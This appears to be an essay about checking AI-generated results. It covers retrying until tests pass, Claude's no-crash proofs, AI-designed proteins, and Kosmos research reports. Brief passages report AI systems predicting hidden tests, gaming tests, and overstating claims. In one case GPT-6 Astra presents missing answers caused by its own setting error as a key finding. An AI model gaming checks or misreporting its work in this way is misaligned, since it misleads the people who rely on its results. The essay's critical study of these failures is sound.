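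Hidden tests prevent a model from writing special cases for the tested inputs, but the model can sometimes still predict what the tests contain. One problem in OpenAI's audit concerned Django, a popular framework for building websites. Its tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had introduced the parameter and that hidden tests would check for new behaviour, and the model began adding it. This was hardly cheating, since Django's developers wanted the parameter, but the model's success depended on its memory of what the tests would require.

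How often models game tests varies with the model, its training and how well people guard the tests, so a rate from one setting is a poor guide to another.

### Retrying until something passes

Running a model again takes little effort, so it is natural to retry after a failed test until something passes. This is harmless with a sound checker, such as multiplication for the factors of RSA-896, but with ordinary tests it can make the results unreliable, even if none of the code is designed to game the tests.

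In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues tested language models on two sets of small programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Each exercise comes with a few basic tests, and other researchers had written much more thorough ones. The team collected at least 200 attempts per HumanEval exercise from each model, kept those that passed the basic tests, and ran the thorough tests on them. Among the programs that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. Some weak models' passing programs were correct less often than a single, unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. Such a model could not catch up through any number of retries, because retrying produces more passing programs without making each one more likely to be correct.

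Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for one task. Let *a* = *pt* be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, and let *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* be the probability that it passes at all. If the generator makes *N* independent attempts and submits a random one of those that passed, the probability that it submits a correct answer is

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

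The second factor, the probability that at least one attempt passes, approaches 1 as *N* grows. The first factor, the acceptance formula, doesn't contain *N*, so on a single task an answer that passes after many retries is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first attempt, provided *p* is the same for every attempt.

The damage comes from mixing tasks of different difficulty. Suppose there are 1,000 easy tasks with *p* = 0.5 and 1,000 hard ones with *p* = 0.001. The tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, so *t* = 1 and *f* = 0.05. With one attempt per task, 500 correct programs and 25 wrong ones pass on the easy tasks. On the hard tasks, one correct program and about 50 wrong ones pass. Altogether, 501 of the 576 accepted programs (87%) are correct.

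If the generator retries until every task has a program that passes, about 952 of the 1,000 programs accepted for the easy tasks are correct. A hard task takes about 20 attempts on average, and the program that passes is nearly always wrong, so only about 20 of the 1,000 programs accepted for the hard tasks are correct. The share of correct programs among all those accepted falls to 49%.

| Attempts allowed per task | Accepted | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
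|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 576 | 501 | 75 | 87% |
| 4 | 1,138 | 908 | 230 | 80% |
| Until every task passes | 2,000 | 972 | 1,028 | 49% |

Retrying produces more correct programs, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong one does. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, one attempt per task gives a net benefit of 426 programs. Four attempts give about 680, the maximum in this example, and retrying without limit gives a net loss of 56. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. Even when attempts cost nothing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero when a wrong program did more harm than a correct one did good.

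The number of attempts is also evidence of whether a passing program is correct. In the example, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct with probability 0.87. For one that passes on the tenth, the probability is about 0.04, because nearly all the easy tasks are finished by then. Someone who receives only the passing program can't tell these cases apart, so a report of a test result should include how many attempts came before it.

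Real tasks can be about this uneven. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves a problem from a standard mathematics collection 27% of the time on average. Based on the measured success rates, ten attempts per problem would produce at least one correct answer for 61% of the problems. The figure would be 96% if every problem were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

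Iyengar's findings about strong models are compatible with those of Stroebl and colleagues because they measure different things. Iyengar finds that *f*, the share of wrong answers that pass, rises as models get better, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are more plausible. Stroebl and colleagues find that the share of passing answers that are wrong falls. Suppose a weak model has *p* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1, a strong one has *p* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, and all correct answers pass. The strong model's wrong answers pass twice as often, but 95% of its passing answers are correct, compared with 71% for the weak model.

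Asking more checkers to vote doesn't reliably solve the problem. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges of answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of them. A majority vote passes those answers nearly every time. Voting made the accepted answers less reliable than a single judge did on these problems, but not on a set of hard science questions. Iyengar advises measuring the rates on a small set of tasks with known answers before deciding how many attempts and checks to run. This works as long as the new tasks resemble the ones measured.

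### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

A proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to test. Until recently such proofs took experts years, so few programs had them. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced, in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. People had written most of this code over many years, but Claude wrote the proofs and some repairs.

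Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs small programs that test a library by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The project team turned 239 of these programs into formal statements. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each is a claim that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

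The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer testing a million inputs a second tests about 30 trillion in a year, a 14-digit number.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. About 600,000 of those lines are for one program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The work took a few weeks.

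A program can't be proved never to crash while it has a bug that makes it crash, so Claude had to repair such bugs before it could finish. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML, which is a common format for structured text. Certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory reserved for them, an error that attackers can often use to take control of a computer. Where Claude changed the code, the proof covers only the repaired version, so anyone running the old version still has the bug. The method failed completely on some targets, and Anthropic said it would publish the specifications it couldn't prove.

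The proofs also assume that each program runs in a single thread, doing one thing at a time. In a program with two threads, one may release a piece of memory while the other is still reading it, and no test of either thread alone would reveal the fault. The proofs further assume that the program contains all its library code, but many programs load some of it from the computer they run on, which may have a different version. There were 239 test programs for 123 libraries, or about two each, so Claude's proofs may not cover a program that calls library functions that the test programs didn't use, or calls the same ones in an unusual order.

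### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A program that ignores its input and exits at once would satisfy the no-crash specification. The libraries do more than that, but the proofs don't establish that they do it correctly. A patch could also remove a crash and make the proof easier by making a library refuse a whole class of valid files. The library's ordinary tests might catch this, so those tests are still useful.

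Many serious bugs break a rule that nobody wrote down. Suppose a file-sharing site lets any user who knows a file's address delete it. The program runs smoothly, but everyone involved assumed that only the owner could delete a file. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof that the program never crashes wouldn't detect them either.

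A richer specification helps. The Anthropic project also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, meets the format's published standard. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the usual interpreter, behaves. A formal description can itself be wrong, so the team looked for differences by running 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the other 850 or so were known edge cases. So the evidence that the proved interpreter matches CPython still came from a sample of programs.

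Tolmach and Klaus (2026), two employees of a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They discuss a report by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who had a model formalise some of Anthropic's software in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but deny that such a run answers the question "is this code correct?". That seems right. Formalisation is easier to trust for finding bugs than for ruling them out, because a programmer can confirm a reported bug by running the code, even if the formal description that led to it was poor, while a claim that there are no bugs depends on the quality of that description.

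Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal shows roughly how much people still have to check. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents proved security properties of Signal's code, such as that a conversation can become secure again after an attacker has stolen its keys. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and a description of the processor. At ten seconds a line, a person would need most of a decade to read the proofs, but only about nine working days to read those 26,000 lines. Judging whether the 26,000 lines capture what Signal's users need would take much longer than reading them.

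### Beneath the proved program

A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, so a proof about the source code can miss bugs that the compiler introduces. The Anthropic project avoided this by proving properties of the compiled instructions, so its proofs apply to the exact files it checked even if the compiler made mistakes. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for working at this level. The proofs still assume that someone has correctly described, in formal terms, what each instruction does and how the operating system responds.

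A valid proof can miss a bug if it relies on an incomplete formal description, as happened with CompCert, a compiler for the language C. Its central parts have a proof, checked by Rocq (then called Coq), that they preserve the meaning of a program. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr at the University of Utah reported on tests of CompCert and other compilers using randomly generated programs. They found bugs in CompCert's front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time. They also found that CompCert could produce an instruction for PowerPC processors that moved a memory address by −44,432, although the instruction's 16 bits for that number only allow values from −32,768 to 32,767. CompCert's formal description of the processor didn't include this limit, so the proof was valid even though the compiler could produce an impossible instruction.

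The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so it did no damage. After about six years of processor time, the Utah team had found no wrong-code errors in the proved part of CompCert's current version, though they had found such errors in every other compiler they tested. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says the phrase "formally verified" doesn't fill him with confidence, because people mean very different things by it. The CompCert results justify a good deal of confidence in the proved part, but everything around it still calls for ordinary caution.

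The proofs for the 123 libraries are similarly limited. They cover only programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that is easier to describe formally than x86, the design in most laptops and servers. Someone who installs libexpat on an x86 laptop runs a different compiled file. Most memory errors in the source code would show up on both processors, so the RISC-V proof is still good evidence about the laptop's copy. But it doesn't cover that copy, because no one has checked the compiler run that produced it.

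## Proteins and materials proposed by AI and tested in the laboratory

Researchers have to try making a newly designed protein or a predicted crystal and measure the result, because nobody can prove beforehand that the protein will stick to its target or that a furnace will produce the crystal. Measurements are noisy, and a spoiled sample or a faulty sensor can cause a false positive or a false negative.

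### Thirty-five hits from 322 designs

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes proteins that the company's general-purpose models designed by reasoning and writing code. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it attaches to. The main experiment tested minibinders, very small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein and blocking it.

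羅 (2026), in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, reports that researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where the new protein should attach, and that the model wrote programs that produced suitable shapes. For the target IL-7Rα, the model began by proposing how the two proteins might interact, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that a specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then chose an amino-acid sequence for each shape, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered the candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) gave a binding signal.

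| Target | Role in the body | Designs with a binding signal |
|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | Promotes inflammation | 18 |
| VEGF-A | Makes blood vessels grow | 8 |
| PD-L1 | Helps some cancer cells evade the immune system | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | Receives a signal that immune cells need | 3 |
| TrkA | Receives a growth signal in nerve cells | 1 |

The 10.9% is a success rate for the whole chain of models, so a stricter filter could have raised it without any improvement in GPT-6.2's designs. In its original 2023 paper, the specialised design model RFdiffusion reached 19% on five targets, including IL-7Rα. OpenAI answered, according to 凤凰网, that hit rates depend heavily on the filtering and on what counts as binding. That is fair, but for the same reason the 10.9% can't show how good GPT-6.2 is at this task.

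OpenAI's models would probably have been poor filters themselves. The company's best internal model scored 0.38 on average at predicting complete protein structures from their sequences, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 scored 0.93.

Hit rates were mostly much higher when GPT-6.2 started from a protein already known to bind and only rewrote its sequence. For the target MDM2, 75 of 88 rewritten minibinders bound, and for IL-4Rα, 128 of 182 rewritten antibody fragments did. The base rate *p* is higher here because the starting shape already works. Still, only 8 of 59 rewritten minibinders for PD-1 bound, even though half of those sequences differed from the original by 15% or less.

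### What a binding test measures

Surface plasmon resonance is a common test of whether two proteins bind. A laboratory fixes one protein to a thin metal film, passes a solution of the other over it, and uses reflected light to detect material collecting on the surface. If the proteins bind, the signal rises and levels off. It falls when the laboratory switches to liquid without the second protein and the bound molecules drift away.

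The usual measure of binding strength is the dissociation constant *K*, the concentration at which half of the binding sites are occupied. At concentration *c*, the occupied share is *c*/(*c* + *K*). At a concentration of 1,000 nanomolar, a design with *K* = 100 nanomolar fills 91% of its sites, and one with *K* = 10,000 nanomolar fills 9%. Whether the second design counts as a binder depends on how weak a signal the laboratory accepts.

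A larger experiment at Anthropic shows how much the threshold for binding matters. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Claude models ran specialised open-source design programs and delivered 30 designs per target in each campaign. Two contract laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. Of the 1,320 designs with usable data, 354 (27%) bound, with dissociation constants from below 0.1 nanomolar to a few thousand. Counting only those below 100 nanomolar leaves 194 binders (15%). Faisal notes that OpenAI published no such constants, so readers can't apply a stricter threshold to its 35 hits.

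The 27% and 11% figures do not show that Claude is the better designer. Claude used programs such as RFdiffusion to generate the shapes, whereas GPT-6.2 generated its own. The targets also differed, and the choice of target had a large effect in Anthropic's experiment, where 72 of 90 designs bound the immune receptor TREM2 but none of 90 bound MBP, a bacterial protein.

A signal can also appear without any binding. One of Claude's designs, meant to bind a Nipah virus protein, passed Twist's automatic quality check. But its signal rose and fell in rectangular steps instead of curves, and the same steps appeared when the laboratory tested an unrelated protein as a control. Such steps come from a change in the liquid's optical properties, so Shanehsazzadeh counted the design as a non-binder.

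### Duhem's problem

In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. Physicists need other assumptions to get a prediction from it, and if the prediction fails, the experiment doesn't show which assumption is wrong.

One of Duhem's examples was a test of Newton's theory that light consists of particles. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but in 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Many physicists concluded that light isn't made of particles. Duhem replied that the error could be anywhere in the theory, including its account of how water acts on the particles. His caution was reasonable, since physicists later brought back particles of light, though very different ones from Newton's.

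Popper accepted that a failed prediction refutes only the premises taken together, and a test of protein binding depends on several premises. A design may fail to bind because it is a bad design, because the laboratory didn't produce it, or because the target fell apart in storage. Adaptyv failed to produce 61 of Claude's designs, and Anthropic counted these as non-binders except for five that bound in Twist's data.

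Controls can rule out some explanations for a failed design. Known binders of MBP worked in Adaptyv's test, so the target was in good condition and the 90 failures are evidence against Claude's designs. For TrkA, the laboratory couldn't produce the known binders it wanted as controls, so a failed design is harder to interpret.

Proof checkers depend on assumptions too, as the July bug in Lean's kernel showed, but anyone can check exactly the same steps again by running the proof file through another checker. To check a result again, a laboratory has to make new samples, and each new experiment brings its own assumptions. Researchers stop testing when they judge the remaining explanations for a result too far-fetched to be worth testing.

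### False hits and repeated tests

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 designs, of which 100 bind (*p* = 0.1). The test detects 90% of binders (*t* = 0.9) and wrongly accepts 5% of non-binders (*f* = 0.05). It therefore accepts 90 binders and 45 non-binders, so only two thirds of its 135 hits are real.

The laboratory then repeats the test on those 135 hits. If the two tests' errors are independent, 81 of the 90 real binders pass again, along with about 2 of the 45 false ones. The share of hits that are real rises from 67% to 97%, but the laboratory loses nine more real binders.

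But the errors may not be independent. Suppose 30 of the 45 false hits are sticky proteins that cling to the sensor itself. They will do so every time, so the repeat removes only the accidental false hits.

| Stage | Real binders | Non-binders | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All designs | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Positive in the first test | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Positive again, independent errors | 81 | about 2 | 97% |
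| Positive again, 30 sticky proteins | 81 | about 31 | 72% |

Repeating a test with the same contaminated sample or badly calibrated instrument can reproduce the same error. A second test is more useful if it would fail for different reasons.

The two laboratories that tested Anthropic's designs used fairly different methods. Adaptyv produced the proteins without living cells and fixed them directly to the sensor, while Twist grew them in human cells, attached to part of an antibody. Adaptyv says in its own account of the project that it received the designs anonymously and didn't know which Claude model had made each one. Neither laboratory saw the other's results. They agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. Because most designs were non-binders, they would have agreed on about 62% even if each had assigned its positive results at random.

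The two laboratories still shared some problems. One target, the mature form of a protein called GDF-8, clumped together and stuck to the sensors at both, so agreement between them would have been weak evidence. Shanehsazzadeh excluded all 120 designs for that target. A milder objection is that Anthropic wrote the rule for combining the two sets of results after both laboratories had reported. However, it applied the same rule to every design and released the data, so anyone can try a different rule.

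The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's 35 hits. If Onava's test had the error rates in the example, about 20 of the 35 would be real. If *f* were 0.01, about 32 would be real. The single hit for TrkA is the least secure. If a fifth of the 322 designs were for TrkA and none of them could bind, a test with *f* = 0.01 would have a 47% chance of producing at least one hit. The finding that some designs bind is therefore much more secure than the finding that all five targets had binders.

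### From binding to a medicine

Even a perfect binding test would not answer most of a drug developer's questions. A protein can attach to PD-L1 without stopping the cancer cell from using it, or it can attach to other proteins as well. 羅 lists specificity, stability, biological activity, safety and effectiveness as untested for OpenAI's designs. The company plans to test next whether such molecules have useful effects, such as killing cancer cells.

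Binding also doesn't show that a design works the way its designer intended. Nobody determined the structure of any of Claude's designs attached to its target, so how they fit together is still a prediction. A design may have bound at a different site from the one Claude chose. That matters a lot to someone who wants to block a particular site or judge the model's reasoning, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants a protein that binds.

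### The A-Lab's new materials

People interpreted the measurements in the protein experiments with some care, but the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, left interpretation mostly to software. In November 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. According to the abstract, the team picked the targets using stability calculations from Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database.

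The laboratory's robots weigh and mix powders, heat them in furnaces, and measure the products with X-rays. Choosing the ingredients and temperatures is difficult. *Future Labs*, a set of slides about the project, notes that there are no well-defined rules for it and that first attempts often produce none of the target material. The A-Lab's software suggested recipes from the published literature and changed them when they failed.

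To do that, it had to work out what the robots had made. Atoms in a crystal lie in regular layers, and X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly off layers a distance *d* apart only at angles θ where 2*d* sin θ is a whole-number multiple of λ. The angles of the peaks in a powder's X-ray pattern therefore depend on which crystals it contains. With a standard X-ray source, the strongest peak of table salt appears at a 2θ of about 32° and that of potassium chloride at about 28°.

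Machine-learning models compared each measured pattern with patterns calculated for known compounds and for the target. A program then ran a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals in the sample until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. The software recorded a success if the fit indicated that the target made up more than half of the powder.

A good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because different crystals can produce nearly the same pattern. A model with more adjustable numbers also usually fits better, whether or not it is right.

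### Why the chemists saw nothing new

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the A-Lab's 41 compounds, plus two more it had made with human help. They concluded that none of the 43 was a new material. They thought the software had misidentified the product in most cases. Some of its fits were too poor to support any conclusion, and some diffraction patterns matched mixtures of known compounds better than the target.

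The most common problem was disorder. In some known crystals, two metals occupy the same kind of site at random. Calculations can't easily handle this randomness, so they assign each metal to fixed sites. The result looks like a different compound with lower symmetry, and a database may list it as undiscovered. Leeman and colleagues think that two thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably known disordered materials.

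When the two metals occupy fixed places in a crystal, the X-ray pattern can show extra peaks, which chemists look for as evidence that the crystal is ordered. But these peaks are very faint if the metals have similar numbers of electrons, as iron and manganese do, because X-rays then hardly distinguish them. The ordered target and the disordered known material therefore pass the A-Lab's test about equally often. In the acceptance formula, *f* is close to *t*, so a pass is almost no evidence of which material the lab made.

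The A-Lab's test for novelty had a similar weakness. A compound counted as new if the Materials Project listed it and the main database of experimentally known crystals did not. The Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, and the experimental database lacks many known ones, so a known material was likely to appear on the target list under an unfamiliar description.

A few of the compounds were correctly identified but already known. Three of them were published after the database snapshot that Google DeepMind used for its predictions. Those three seem to me the most encouraging results in the paper, because the predictions were right and the robots made the compounds, and only the claim to be first was wrong.

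Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, answered early criticism online with further analysis supporting the claim that the laboratory had made its targets. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a reasonable defence of the automation, and Leeman and colleagues also praise the automated synthesis and the choice of recipes. But this defence doesn't support the claim of novelty, which depended on the refinements.

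When a fit is very poor, the data don't show that the target material is present, but they may not rule it out either. The critics' conclusion is therefore easier to defend as "no new material has been shown" than as "no new material was made". Making purer samples and measuring their composition could settle particular cases, since measuring a mixture gives only an average over everything in it.

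Leeman and colleagues attributed part of the problem to looking only for confirmation. The software checked whether the target could explain the pattern, but it should also have checked whether known compounds could explain it just as well. They recommended testing every known material that could plausibly form from the same ingredients, including leftover starting powders, before announcing a new one. They also judged that automated refinement was not yet reliable enough to do this without a chemist.

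## Research reports by AI systems, checked statement by statement

Some AI systems now read papers, analyse data and write research reports on their own. A research report usually makes dozens of claims of different kinds, so a reader can't accept or reject the whole report on the basis of a single test. The reader can redo an analysis or look up a cited paper, but has no comparable procedure for deciding whether the report's conclusions follow from the evidence.

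### How Kosmos produces a report

A scientist gives Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, a dataset and a research question. Kosmos then works in cycles for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks, some for an agent that writes and runs analysis code and others for one that searches for and reads papers. It saves summaries of the results in a shared store and uses them to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. At the end it writes three or four reports, in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

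*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that automate research, mostly in computing. Of these, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or logs that a reader needs to repeat a run. Only 38% reported any check that their results were new.

### Grading 102 statements

To measure Kosmos's accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The scientists didn't see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited, so they had to write their own analyses and find their own sources. The counts in this table are inferred from the published percentages.

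| Kind of statement | What the grader did | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Tried to reproduce it from the dataset | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | Judged whether it followed from the results | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

At the overall rate, about five of the 25 statements behind a typical Kosmos finding would be wrong. The rate for syntheses is the least certain. With only 19 of them, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. When graders found some statements too vague to judge, the team clarified them and asked for a definite verdict, but an ordinary reader doesn't get that clarification.

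The three percentages also measure different things. For syntheses, graders were instructed to assume that the report's results were correct and to judge only whether the statement was a reasonable inference from them. The 57.9% therefore excludes errors in the results themselves. If a synthesis draws on two analyses and one statement from the literature, and errors are independent, all three are correct with probability 0.60. The probability that the synthesis is a reasonable inference from correct results is then about 0.35, and such an inference can still be false.

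### Why the syntheses did worst

One report concerned mice that had cooled into a state like hibernation. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane fats in these mice, compared with 30.0% in similarly treated mice that the researchers kept warm. Kosmos inferred that the mice were adapting to the cold by changing their membranes. The grader rejected this inference. Untreated mice, at 30.6%, did not clearly differ from either group, and a change of one percentage point may be too small to keep a membrane working in the cold.

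The percentages could all be right, so repeating the calculation would not have exposed this mistake. The grader had to compare the third group, know how membranes work and judge how large a difference matters. A new conclusion also can't be looked up, and the same data may have several other explanations.

Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and their evaluators noticed that it often overstates its claims. Yet the syntheses are the reason to read the report. Few people want to know the exact share of polyunsaturated fat in a mouse's brain unless it helps explain how the brain survives the cold.

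Newer models have the same weakness. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 met about 82% in a second round in November, but that no model met the full standard on any task. These figures count requirements rather than true statements, so they can't be compared directly with Kosmos's 79.4%.

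In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Repeating the experiment with the same limit would probably give a similar percentage, so a check of that number alone would not catch the error.

In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

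### The parts of one finding

Scar tissue in the heart muscle contributes to heart failure. Kosmos reported that people with more of the protein SOD2 in their blood may develop less of this scarring. The evidence came from Mendelian randomisation, which relies on people inheriting gene variants by chance, regardless of habits such as diet or exercise. If variants that raise a protein's level are also associated with less scarring, the protein may be protective.

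The easiest check is to rerun Kosmos's code. This confirms that the code produces the reported numbers, but not that the code is right. In the report on the cooled mice, the agent had apparently mixed up values from different animals, and a rerun would have repeated the error. For SOD2, people checked the result better by analysing the same data themselves. They estimated the effect at −0.258, against Kosmos's −0.231. Each analysis singled out 32 proteins, and 31 of them were the same. This makes a coding error unlikely, but both analyses would share any fault in the data or the general method.

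Reading the literature gives a less favourable result. Kosmos proposed that one gene variant changes the amount of SOD2 by disrupting the site where miR-222, a small regulating molecule, attaches to the gene's message. A published paper supports the claim that miR-222 attaches to that part of the message, but it doesn't identify the exact site, and databases of predicted sites list none at this variant. Someone who only confirmed that the paper exists and discusses both molecules would have accepted the statement.

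Kosmos's suggested interpretation was that SOD2 in the bloodstream protects the heart through its effects on blood pressure and the lining of the blood vessels. Most earlier evidence about SOD2 concerns its work inside cells. A variant that raises SOD2 in the blood may also raise it in heart cells, and the genetic analysis can't show which of the two matters. The analysis also measured scarring only indirectly, using a reading from heart scans that rises with swelling too. Mitchener and colleagues consider the idea biologically reasonable because related proteins work in the bloodstream, which is enough reason to test the explanation but not to believe it.

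An experiment could change the amount of SOD2 and measure the effect on scarring, with the usual laboratory noise. Such tests were under way when the paper appeared. Until the results are available, the statistical link is well supported, the binding site is doubtful, and the route through the blood is a guess.

### A hypothesis that matched an unpublished result

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, proposes hypotheses and leaves the experiments to people. It consists of several agents that suggest ideas, criticise them and refine the best ones. In its best-known test, José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa of Imperial College London gave it a question whose answer they had found but not yet published.

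Their question was about pieces of DNA that carry genes between bacteria in shells like those of viruses. A virus that infects bacteria normally injects its DNA through a tail, but these shells have no tails of their own. The Imperial team had found that they use tails from viruses, and the co-scientist's top hypothesis was the same. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the team had held back the result because of a pending patent, and concludes that the system could not have had any information about it. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

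ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025) quotes the writer David Gerard, who objected that the system had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's team containing a version of the hypothesis. A New Scientist passage, reposted on a forum by brianpeiris, gives the details. The 2023 paper already said that these pieces of DNA steal tails, but the team then thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. Later experiments showed that it also picks up tails floating outside cells. The remaining step was therefore much smaller than Horizons implies, although it took the team years.

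New Scientist suggested that the system may have succeeded because it missed the restriction that had held the researchers back. If so, its success is weak evidence of insight, because a generator that overlooks restrictions will be right only when those restrictions are mistaken.

Penadés accepted that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and credited the system with putting the bits together. In a second reply, quoted in the forum thread *sparks of original thought*, he said the system had produced four other hypotheses that made sense, including one that his team had never thought of and was now working on. Levey reports in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that Dias da Costa also values the system for combining evidence and ruling out dead ends. These are good reasons to use the system, but they don't support the claim that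 it had no information about the answer.

### What a match is evidence for

The evidence that the shells pick up tails outside cells comes from the Imperial experiments, and the co-scientist's agreement adds very little to it. The match is mainly evidence that the base rate *p* of the generator's hypotheses is not tiny.

The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a match was by chance. If 20 explanations had seemed plausible, a random choice of one would be right one time in 20, while a random list of five would include the right one a quarter of the time. The match is therefore stronger evidence because the hypothesis was the system's first choice. If people had put many other questions to the system without getting a match, this one would count for less.

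An unpublished result can still influence an AI system's answer, through related papers or because someone who knows the result unintentionally hints at it in the question. For example, Kosmos reproduced two main findings of a paper on networks of nerve cells: that the numbers of connections follow a particular statistical distribution, and that several measurements of a cell rise together in a regular way. Because the paper was already online, Mitchener and colleagues repeated the run with models trained before it appeared, and got the same findings. This was a good precaution against memorised answers, but the question they gave Kosmos still hinted at both findings by asking about the distributions and about links between the measurements.

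A prediction made before anyone has the result avoids most of these worries. An existing but unpublished result would be just as good a test if we could be sure that nothing had leaked, but that is hard to establish afterwards. The hypothesis that was new to Penadés's team is therefore valuable, whether it turns out to be right or wrong.

The co-scientist has also made suggestions that people later tested. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* describes how Gary Peltz's team studied liver scarring in small pieces of laboratory-grown tissue. One drug the system suggested, vorinostat, looked promising enough for the team to gather more data, while drugs aimed at better-supported targets did not reduce the scarring. Nobody had done the experiment before, so the system couldn't have copied its outcome, though earlier papers on similar drugs may have helped it.

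Using a recent paper that the model has never seen, and counting failures as well as successes, also prevents leaks. Epoch asked agents to invent a technique for training AI models that was as good as the one in such a paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), whose subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise", reports that the best attempts achieved 15% of the original technique's improvement.

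### Models as judges of research reports

Checking a Kosmos report takes an expert a long time, and Mitchener and colleagues gave some of the work to their own data analysis agent. Kosmos had claimed that certain nerve cells in ageing mice lose proteins that keep their outer membranes in order, which may lead the brain's immune cells to attack them. The agent tested this claim five times on the original data and five times on data from another research group, and all ten runs supported it. The other group's data provided a real test, but repeating the analysis with the same agent adds much less, because the agent may make the same mistake every time.

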